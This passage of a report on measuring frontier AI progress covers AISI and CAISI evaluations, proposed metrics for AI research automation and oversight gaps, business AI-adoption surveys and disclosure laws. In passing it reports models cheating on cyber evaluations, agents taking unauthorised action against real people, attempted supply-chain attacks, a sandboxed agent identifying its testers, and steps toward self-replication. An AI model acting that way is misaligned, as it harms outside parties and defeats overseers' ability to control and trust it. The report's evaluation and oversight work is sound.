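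A week later, President Trump ordered the US government to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*). AISI now mentions an American partner called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is apparently CAISI's new name.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

For its first two years, AISI shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published an overview for the public, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers more than 30 models from 2022 to October 2025. AISI tested the models' skills in hacking, in chemistry and biology, and in working autonomously. It also examined their safeguards, the risk of losing control of them, and their effects on society.

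AISI normally gave a model ten attempts at each task. A model that succeeded three times scored 0.3 on that task, and its overall score was the average across tasks. The table shows how the best models' results changed.

| Field | Measure | Earlier result | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Success on tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Cyber | Length of task with a 50% chance of success | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
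| Autonomy | Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Autonomy | Success on 11 simplified steps towards copying itself to other computers | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% |
| Biology | Score on open-ended questions, compared with experts | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher |

Only the length of cyber tasks gives a growth rate comparable with METR's time horizon. AISI estimated that this length doubled about every eight months, and called the figure an upper bound, so the real doubling time may have been shorter. It gave no doubling time for biology because it compared models' scores with experts' scores instead of measuring how long the work takes.

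The biology percentages compare models with experts, who had PhDs or similar experience and scored only 38% on AISI's questions. A model that did 60% better than the experts scored about 61%, and a perfect score would be 163% better. This measure will therefore flatten out as models approach full marks, even if they keep getting better at biology.

AISI also tested whether models help non-experts write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably at the usual 95% level). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the internet group's rate. This is better evidence of practical usefulness than a question-and-answer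 test, though a feasible protocol is still far from a successful experiment.

The self-replication result needs more caution. The models did best at early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there. A real attempt would require every step to work in sequence without anyone noticing.

AISI did not name the models or companies in its charts, explaining that it wanted to show general trends rather than compare developers. It also withheld details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. The reason for withholding task details is stronger, since a detailed biology test might help someone do harm and a model's name would not. Companies that cooperate voluntarily may also prefer a report that does not rank them, although AISI does not give this as a reason.

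Without model names, outsiders cannot tell whether a trend depends on one company's models, or check AISI's scores against the ECI. They also cannot correct the dates of some models from before 2025, for which AISI tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. This makes the older models look better than they were at the time, and progress look slower.

The scores may also be too low. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave a leading model for hacking tasks, and the model's score rose by nearly ten percentage points. AISI cannot do this for every model it tests.

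### Faster growth in 2026

AISI planned regular editions of the report, but published its main updates of 2026 as separate articles, many of which name the models. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks at 4.7 months. At that pace, task length grows almost sixfold a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier doubling time of eight months.

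The starting date may explain part of this difference. The chart in the December report went back to early 2023, while the new estimate begins with the first reasoning models in late 2024. The change in threshold from 50% to 80% success matters less, because AISI's November 2025 estimate was eight months at both thresholds. METR's results for software tasks since late 2024 imply a doubling time of 4.2 months, which makes it less likely that AISI's figure is peculiar to its own tests. When any one model was left out, AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months.

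Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than this faster trend predicted. AISI could not say how much better, because its tests had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and had few timings for the longest six, so, like METR, it has too few long, well-measured tasks.

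AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. But newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit probably hides some of the recent growth. In July, AISI reported that raising such limits changes how fast frontier models appear to improve. It also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could inflate scores if testers miss it.

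AISI also runs harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower". The version AISI tested earlier had failed to complete it, so recording a single release date for a model can miss real progress between its versions.

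### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations concentrate on Chinese open-weight models, which it can download and test without their makers' permission. The first evaluation covered three DeepSeek models, and the next, in December 2025, covered Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI conducted the last evaluation in the table jointly with AISI.

| Published | Chinese model | Capability tests | American models for comparison | Main finding |
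|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 13 (of 19 benchmarks in all) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 8 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Best Chinese model yet, but only modestly better than V3.1 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind |
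| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 9 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months old |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 2, both cyber | Not named | Far behind the strongest models at hacking |

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, presented the first evaluation as a national victory, announcing that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's figures support this for only some skills. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%.

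The mandate also affects what CAISI measures. For example, CAISI tested how often models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of them when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. These results may matter to a buyer, but they have little to do with AI progress.

However, CAISI has published findings that do not suit the politicians. In 2025 it reported that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but by May 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In its 2025 security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI later tried publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none worked.

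CAISI also took some care to let GLM-5.2 perform well. It ran the model in the 8-bit format that Z.ai seems to use for its own customers, and checked that it could reproduce two of the company's reported scores. For the mathematics tests it used a prompt from Z.ai, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

### How CAISI calculates a lag

CAISI estimates how many months a model is behind by putting all models on one scale with a simpler version of the ECI's formula. This version fits a difficulty to each task rather than each benchmark, and assumes that all tasks have the same slope.

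CAISI then scales the scores so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The measured lag depends on how CAISI weights its benchmarks. In the V4 Pro evaluation, CAISI gave five fields equal weight and split each field's weight equally among its benchmarks. Mathematics had three benchmarks, while hacking and abstract reasoning had one each. Among the nine benchmarks used to test V4 Pro, the three where it trailed Opus 4.6 the most carry half of the total weight. Weighting fields equally is reasonable, but weighting benchmarks equally would have been too, and would probably have made the lag look shorter.

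By July, the list of fields no longer included abstract reasoning. V4 Pro had done badly on that test, so dropping the test may partly explain why the gap appeared to narrow from eight months to about six. The gap also varies by model, and two evaluations are too few to show a trend.

### Kimi K3 and the unnamed American models

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot planned to release the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted limited the institutes to a few tests. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model must turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser into a working attack.

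Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The institutes did not name those models. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 57% for Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Opus 4.8, so at least one of the unnamed models must have been much stronger than Mythos Preview. Kimi K3 was 44 points behind the unnamed models' average but only about nine behind GPT-5.5, which had come out that spring.

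GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the first document and 24% in the second, so scores from the two are not exactly comparable, but the difference is far too small to change the overall conclusion. Calculating how many months behind Kimi K3 was requires the names and release dates of the models it was compared with.

On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, which may put a model that uses many tokens per step at a disadvantage. A company that runs such a model cheaply could let it work for longer.

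AISI's own estimates put open-weight models closer to the frontier. In July 2026, it found them four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, suggests the gap has since stayed about the same. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, four months after Mythos 5, and matched it on three new cyber ranges.

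The choice of test can shift such estimates by months, even when no national interest is involved. In its 2025 report, AISI calculated a general gap of four months using Artificial Analysis's index and eight months using METR's time horizons. It suggested that companies behind the frontier may tune their models more to well-known benchmarks, or that open models may struggle more with long tasks.

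### What governments can do that nonprofits cannot

A state institute can get help from people with classified knowledge. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and CAISI has built private benchmarks with other federal agencies. A nonprofit can hire former officials, but they can't pass on classified information about which attacks would work. This expertise matters most in testing for weapons and hacking capabilities, and offers little advantage in measuring how well a model writes software.

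Standing agreements also let the institutes run tests that would get an ordinary customer's account suspended. AISI has tried to break the safeguards of leading models with the companies' cooperation, and has succeeded with every system it tested. This took an expert ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. In 2026 AISI also tested the systems companies use to monitor AI inside their own organisations.

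These agreements make CAISI less independent of American companies than its work on Chinese models suggests. It can download those models, but only the American companies can supply the versions without system-level safeguards that it uses for comparison. A company that disliked the comparison could refuse, leaving CAISI with only the public version.

Governments are not always better at handling dangerous tests. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents at AISI took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident, later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack, and strengthened the security of its testing. Earlier that year, an agent in an isolated AISI environment worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member.

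It is harder to judge how freely the institutes can publish. AISI's 2025 report named no companies, but in September 2026 AISI reported by name that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI was evidently able to publish a finding that embarrassed a company it depends on for access. Outsiders don't know how typical this was because they can't see which results AISI has kept within government.

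AISI's tests also include simplified AI research tasks. These can show whether a model is able to do such work, but not how much of it the model does at a company. To measure that, the institute would need internal records like those METR saw at Anthropic.

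## Fourteen proposed measures of research automation and who could collect them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures of research automation, most of which depend on companies' internal records. Chan works at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

The fourteen measures are meant to show how far automation has gone, whether it speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety, and whether people can still oversee the results. The proposal defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a company's research needs and how much it gets. Suppose AI agents write 1,000 code changes a week, 200 of them need careful checking, and people check 150, leaving a gap of 50. If the agents write 3,000 changes, the same proportion need checking, and people still check 150, the gap grows to 450. But if the agents also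 become more reliable, so that only one change in twenty needs checking, the gap disappears.

| Group | Measures | What outsiders can estimate now |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 1. AI scores on research tasks<br>2. People, AI and mixed teams compared on the same tasks<br>3. Whether a company's oversight catches deliberate sabotage<br>4. Tests for misaligned behaviour<br>5. Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score | 1, 2 and 4 for released models; 5 roughly |
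| Staff surveys | 6. How staff use AI and how much time it saves them<br>7. AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Neither, unless the company lets its staff answer |
| Records of daily work | 8. How researchers spend their time<br>9. Defects in AI's work, by level of human review<br>10. Attempts by AI to subvert research | None |
| Records of the organisation | 11. Number of researchers and the spread of their performance<br>12. Distribution of computation<br>13. Capital share of research spending<br>14. What AI may do without human approval | 11 and 12 roughly |

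Chan and colleagues think the measures work best together. For example, an increase in AI's role in high-stakes decisions matters more when defects in its work are also rising.

Most of the measures describe automation that has already happened, and research speed does not rise in proportion to it. Suppose a project takes people 100 days and AI does any part of it ten times as fast. Automating the first tenth of the work shortens the project from 100 days to 91, or by 9%. Automating the last tenth shortens it from 19 days to 10, or by 47%. When most of the work is already automated, a small rise in measured automation could therefore speed up research a lot.

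### Counting researchers

To measure headcount, a company would count the AI researchers on each team, leaving out people who build products or work in areas such as marketing and law. It would also estimate how much the researchers' performance varies, using salaries, computing budgets or the number of code changes each person makes. If AI lets a few people do the work of many, headcount might fall, leaving fewer people to oversee the AI. A growing gap in performance could mean some researchers get much more out of AI than others.

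Personnel departments already hold most of these numbers, and outsiders can estimate headcount from sites such as LinkedIn. But public profiles often don't show whether an engineer works on research or on products, and outsiders can't see computing budgets.

Headcount can also grow while a company is quickly automating its research. As long as research still needs people for some steps, such as choosing its direction, AI makes each person more productive and may give the company a reason to hire. A company that runs short of money, meanwhile, could shrink without automating anything. Headcount is therefore probably a poor early indicator, though a fall in research staff at a company whose models keep improving quickly would be hard to explain without automation.

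### Where the computation goes

The twelfth measure is how a company divides its computation among training, evaluation, experiments, serving customers and internal inference, which means running models for the company's own staff. Internal inference includes running coding and research agents, so its growth may indicate that AI is doing more of the research.

Comparing internal inference with computation for customers helps to distinguish automation from company growth. Suppose a company uses 10 units of computation on internal inference and 40 on customers. If both triple in a year, to 30 and 120, the ratio stays at one to four, and the company may just have grown. If internal inference grows to 60 while computation for customers still grows to 120, the ratio rises to one to two, which is better evidence of automation. The ratio would also rise if customers left for a competitor, so it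 is best read alongside the two totals.

Efficiency gains can distort the result too. If a new model does the same work with half the computation, agents could do 50% more research while internal inference fell by a quarter. Companies may also classify the same work differently. When an agent trains a small model as an experiment, one company might count all the computation as internal inference, while another might count most of it as experiments.

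Companies probably track their computation closely because it is expensive and they have to reserve chips months ahead. Outsiders can estimate the broad split from spending, as Epoch AI has done, but they can't see how much went to agents. Chan and colleagues rate this measure as highly sensitive because it would show competitors how much computation a company has and how productively the company uses it.

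### Capital share

The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computation:

capital share = 100 × research computation / (research computation + staff + other research costs).

A company that spends $6 billion on computation and $2 billion on staff, with no other costs, has a capital share of 75%. If it triples its spending on computation and spends the same on staff, the share rises to 90%. The rise could mean that AI agents now do work that people used to do, but the table shows how a company could also reach 90% without automating anything more.

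| Case | Computation for AI agents | Other research computation | Staff | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $1 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | 75% |
| Next year, with larger training runs | $1 billion | $17 billion | $2 billion | 90% |
| Next year, with many more agents | $13 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | 90% |
| Next year, with many more agents and staff pay trebled | $13 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion | 75% |

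In the last case, the company runs 13 times as much agent computation as before, but its capital share has not changed. Companies compete hard for researchers, so rising pay could easily hide automation in this way. Higher chip prices would raise the share even if the company did the same research.

The measure also becomes less sensitive as it approaches 100%. At 90%, a company spends nine times as much on computation as on staff. At 95%, it spends 19 times as much, so the ratio has more than doubled while the measure has risen by only five percentage points. Publishing the ratio instead would avoid this problem.

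The capital share is still attractive because it is easy to calculate. Companies already record research spending for budgets and tax, and the tax definition of research could make their figures comparable. Chan and colleagues suggest interpreting it alongside the distribution of computation, which would distinguish the two cases in which the share is 90%.

More financial information may become public as AI companies sell shares. Anthropic, for example, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October. To calculate a capital share from company accounts, an outsider needs research spending divided into computation and pay, not just a single total for research and development.

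### Who would collect the data, and who has started

Chan and colleagues divide the work among three groups. Companies would track automation, its effects on oversight, and whether AI helps safety research as much as capabilities research. They could start with evaluations and staff surveys, which are cheap, and with the data they already have on spending, headcount and computation. Third parties, such as nonprofits, would estimate headcount and computation from public sources, design standard survey questions, and write software that records how researchers spend their time. Governments would set up confidential reporting.

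Some of this measurement has begun. Anthropic and OpenAI have surveyed their staff, and Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates its computation. METR saw Anthropic's headcounts and computation data but could not publish much of what it learned.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles what companies had disclosed by November about how people review AI agents. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged, which is at most one in a million of all transcripts. This figure covers only monitoring for harmful behaviour, and researchers may check much more of the agents' output in their ordinary work. Measuring that would require the records of defects and review that Chan and colleagues propose.

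Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research conclude that companies still disclose such information voluntarily and sporadically, and that each company uses its own measures. They want CAISI to set up a task force to write a common standard quickly. Companies would report the information to the government, publish it in safety reports, or do both.

They put somewhat more emphasis than Chan and colleagues on who reviews the work and who makes the decisions, because they think companies are close to handing all the execution of research to agents. This seems sensible for companies where agents already write more than 90% of the code, since measuring the remaining rise to 100% would add little information. But decisions are harder to count than code. For example, if an agent proposes an experiment and a manager approves it in ten seconds, the company could record that as a human decision.

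### Confidential reports and industry totals

Companies have good reasons not to publish some of these numbers, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide figures. They name four candidates: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, the distribution of computation, and the capital share.

Statistics offices handle business data in much the same way. A business reports its figures in confidence, and the office publishes totals that combine them with figures from many other businesses. The method works well for restaurants because there are many of them, but only a few companies train frontier models.

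If only two companies report, publishing their total reveals each company's figure to the other. Suppose their internal agents use 40 and 60 units of computation, and the government publishes the total of 100. The company that used 40 can subtract its own figure to learn that its competitor used 60, and the competitor can do the same calculation. Publishing the average of 50 would not help, since each company knows there are only two and can double it to get the total.

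Adding a third company to the total gives only limited protection. If the three use 70, 20 and 10 units, the company that used 20 can work out that the other two used 80. If it also knows that the smallest company used at most 15, it can conclude that the largest used at least 65. For this reason, statistics offices often withhold totals that one or two firms dominate. A change in which companies report can also reveal one company's use. If five companies report a total of 200, and the total rises to 260 when a sixth joins the next quarter, anyone can reasonably guess that the newcomer used about 60.

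An office can disguise individual figures by adding random noise to what it publishes, but the noise must be large enough to hide one company's contribution. An error of 20 units would hardly affect a total for a thousand companies, whereas it is a fifth of the total in the two-company example. Noise that protected those two companies would therefore make the statistic nearly useless.

The US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis can no longer protect data by adding noise. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, to which both belong, limited them to withholding a figure or making it coarser by rounding it, combining it with others or giving a range. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) reports that Census Bureau leaders interpret the order as also banning data swapping, in which an office exchanges values between records.

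The department said it wanted to put accuracy first. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) objects that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding, and that the order will leave the public with less data, less privacy or both. The order covers businesses as well as people, but it does not apply to NIST, which runs CAISI.

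Ranges would protect AI companies a little better than exact totals. If the government published "75 to 125" instead of 100, the company that used 40 units would learn only that its competitor used between 35 and 85. But the total could grow by half, from 80 to 120, without changing the published range.

Industry-wide averages can also hide the most important changes. Suppose five companies each use 10% of their computation for internal agents and a sixth uses 40%. The average is 15%. If the sixth company raises its share to 70% and the others stay the same, the average becomes 20%, as it would if every company had increased its share by five points. Officials with the individual reports would notice the difference, but the public would see only the average.

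Confidential reporting is therefore more useful to governments than to everyone else. Its usefulness to governments also depends on which agency receives the reports. US law allows the Census Bureau to use businesses' answers only for statistics. This encourages honest reporting but would prevent the bureau from warning a regulator about a particular company. CAISI could receive reports for that purpose, though companies might then be less open with it.

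False reports also do more damage when there are few companies. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might understate its automation because it fears government intervention. One false answer could reverse the result of a survey of six companies, though it would make no difference to a national survey with tens of thousands of answers. To produce an industry total, someone, perhaps an embedded evaluator, would need to check each company's records.

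### How the US Census Bureau measures business use of AI

Official statistics are better suited to measuring how AI spreads through the rest of the economy. Goldschlag (2026) argues in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* that the statistical infrastructure for this already exists. The best-known American example is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has included questions about AI since 2023.

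According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses a year and divides them into six groups of about 200,000. It contacts one group every two weeks, so each business hears from it every 12 weeks. The sample covers nearly all businesses with employees, apart from farms and a few other categories.

Answering is voluntary, and only about 16% of businesses responded in the winter of 2023–24, when the Bureau first added a longer set of questions on AI. The Bureau corrects for differences in response between states, sectors and sizes of business. If 10% of restaurants and 20% of software companies of the same size respond, each restaurant's answer counts roughly twice as much. But this can't correct for differences in response within a group. If restaurants that use AI are more likely to fill in an online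 form, the estimate of AI use will still be too high.

According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 25.0% of businesses said they had used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier. The U.S. Census Bureau changed the wording of its question twice around this period (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

| When the Bureau asked | What it asked about | Share answering yes |
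|---|---|---|
| Until autumn 2025 | AI "in producing goods or services" | 10% in September 2025 |
| From 17 November 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% at first, 24.6% by early October 2026 |
| From 19 October 2026 | "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

After the first change, a business that used AI only to write emails could answer yes. Reported use rose from 10% in September 2025 (Goldschlag) to 17.3% two months later under the new question. Under the old wording, it had grown by only 3.9 percentage points over a whole year (Federal Reserve, 2026), so most of the jump must have come from the new wording.

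The second change followed President Trump's order to call AI "Super Intelligence". The Bureau added that the technology was formerly known as AI and gave longer, newer examples, such as generating marketing material and code. The unfamiliar name might reduce the number of yes answers, while the examples might increase it. The result fell by 0.4 points and then rose by 0.8. If about 32,000 businesses answer each time, chance could easily cause a fall of 0.4 points, so the renaming seems to have had little effect overall.

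The 25% figure counts every business equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026) reports from the same survey that 18% of businesses used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when businesses are weighted by number of employees. Suppose nine businesses have ten employees each and don't use AI, while a tenth has 110 employees and does. Counting businesses equally gives 10%, while weighting them by employees gives 55%, even if only one person at the large business uses AI.

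Other surveys taken at about the same time produced even higher figures. Brown's *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (2026) compares the Census Bureau's 18% with the 41% of workers who said in one survey that they used generative AI for their jobs, and the 78% found by an Atlanta Fed business survey weighted by employees. The European Union asks businesses about eight named technologies instead of AI in general, and the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* suggests that the American question may miss a substantial share of what the European one would count. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a payments company whose customers may not be typical.

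None of these figures measures how much work AI does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) describes extra questions about how businesses use AI in 15 functions, including research and development. The answers could show how many businesses use AI in research, but they would not be useful for frontier AI companies, which would all answer yes. The Foundation for American Innovation has proposed adding the amount spent on AI to the Bureau's annual survey of business finances, which businesses must answer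 by law. If frontier companies also reported research pay and computation there, the Bureau could calculate a capital share, though publishing figures for so few companies would still be a problem.

### Usage records and access for researchers

AI companies have much more detailed information about what their customers do. Anthropic publishes some of it in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts, such as how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude and whether Claude succeeded. The March edition covered a week in February, but by June, Anthropic (2026) was sampling often enough to see how use varied by the hour, and had started surveying people about how they thought AI was changing their work.

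These records avoid some weaknesses of the Census survey. A manager who fills in the survey may not know what employees use AI for, but a transcript shows the task. The Decoder reports that Anthropic sharply reduced its forecast for American productivity after it began to account for Claude's failures.

But usage records can't provide an adoption rate. If 25 of 100 businesses use AI and ten of those use Claude, the Census Bureau can estimate the 25%. Anthropic can study the ten in detail but can't tell how many of the other 90 use a competitor's model. Heavy users also dominate its records, so a few businesses with automated systems could outweigh thousands of small ones. Combining Anthropic's records with the Census Bureau's estimates would be more useful than using either alone.

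Outsiders can download the Index's data from Anthropic and analyze the published categories, but they can't reclassify the transcripts or check whether Claude judged its own success correctly. An economist could measure how often people use Claude for machine-learning research only if Anthropic had created a suitable category.

Researchers could use the records without taking copies. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies hire outside organisations to collect data by standard methods. The US government already lets approved researchers study confidential statistics in secure centres, after they promise to keep what they see secret. An AI company could offer similar access, or run a researcher's queries on its records and return only totals. But APDU warns that the government's centres are expensive and slow to use.

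Companies should limit how much they share of their customers' conversations, which contain private information. The records of a company's own research agents are more relevant to measuring research automation, and they mostly contain the company's own secrets, so it can decide whether to let an evaluator read them. Chan and colleagues propose that an AI classifier sort these records by type of work, much as Anthropic sorts its customers' conversations. An evaluator could then check the classifier by reading a random sample of sessions. If 30% of sessions involve designing experiments, a sample of 200 would usually give an estimate within about six percentage points of that figure.

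## What companies disclose by choice and by law

AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what to tell the public about their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index records what they disclose. A foundation model is a large AI model, such as GPT or Claude, that people can adapt to many uses. Researchers from Stanford and other American universities have published three editions of the index since October 2023.

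### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's flagship model. In the latest of the three editions, 34 questions cover the data, computation and money that went into the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects. A company earns one point for each adequate disclosure.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions. Seven companies submitted reports covering all of them, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89.4% of them. Each company could then correct mistakes or disclose more, and scores rose by almost ten points on average.

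The final average was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

Training data and computation were among the topics on which companies disclosed the least. Companies earned an average of 26% of the points for computation, and Anthropic and OpenAI earned none. Only IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed how much computation their final training run took. The companies that disclosed the least about computation probably trained the models that used the most, so outsiders have to guess the figures that would be most useful to know exactly.

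Companies were more willing to publish test scores, and 12 of the 13 did so, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce the scores. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the test questions, so readers could not tell how much a model might have memorised.

IBM also broke down the roughly $10 million it spent on one small model. It spent $4 million on data processing and $2 million each on searching for good training settings, the final pretraining run, and later training and experiments. Anyone who assumed from the total that most of it paid for pretraining would have overestimated the cost of that run several times over. The company Writer spent about $6 million of its $7–8 million on computation, so one company's proportions are a poor guide to another's.

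### What the lower scores mean

The fall from 58 to 41 probably exaggerates how much companies' behaviour changed. Only nine questions stayed the same between the two editions, and 55 were new. The researchers also made some of the older questions stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI also joined the index in 2025, and all three scored below average.

Fewer companies cooperated as well. The fourteen that submitted reports in 2024 each published new information relevant to about 17 questions on average. A company that stops submitting reports loses an easy way to gain points, so the index partly measures willingness to work with the researchers. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10^23 operations to train its model, and gave no such figure in 2025.

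Every question has equal weight, so the total is a weak guide to how much a company helps outsiders measure progress. Publishing terms of use, as all 13 companies did, counts as much as disclosing training compute. Anthropic came fourth with no points for computation. The researchers also give credit to a company that explains why it lacks a figure and names whoever has it. They have no internal records to check disclosures against.

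Voluntary disclosure can also increase quickly, as Anthropic's did in 2026 when it released figures on its computation. Nothing obliges it to update them.

Stanford's AI Index, a broader annual collection of AI data, also found less openness in 2026, warning that "data transparency is declining" (quoted in Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Almost every leading developer reports capability benchmarks in detail, but reporting on matters such as fairness and privacy is patchy. The AI Index therefore relies on two incident databases, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The increase could come from more harm, wider use of AI or more press attention. Since both indexes come largely from Stanford, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

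### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Several laws now make some disclosure compulsory.

| Law | In force | Who has to comply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties limited to those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents within 15 days |
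| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Keep technical documentation; evaluate the riskiest models and report serious incidents |

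Under California's law, a large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it also has to summarise its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it has to describe what kind of information it redacted and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

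SB 53 does not require a company to disclose its training compute, how many researchers it employs or how much of its research AI does. The closest requirement is that companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. A company that thought its research agents might escape its control would have to include that risk. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly anonymised report on incidents, though with so few companies it may have to leave out much of the detail.

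SB 53's computation threshold also excludes some important models. Most Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, so Anthropic could apparently have released them without the report that the law requires for a frontier model. It publishes long system cards anyway, and it still has duties under the law if any of its models crossed the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold will exclude increasingly capable models. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them.

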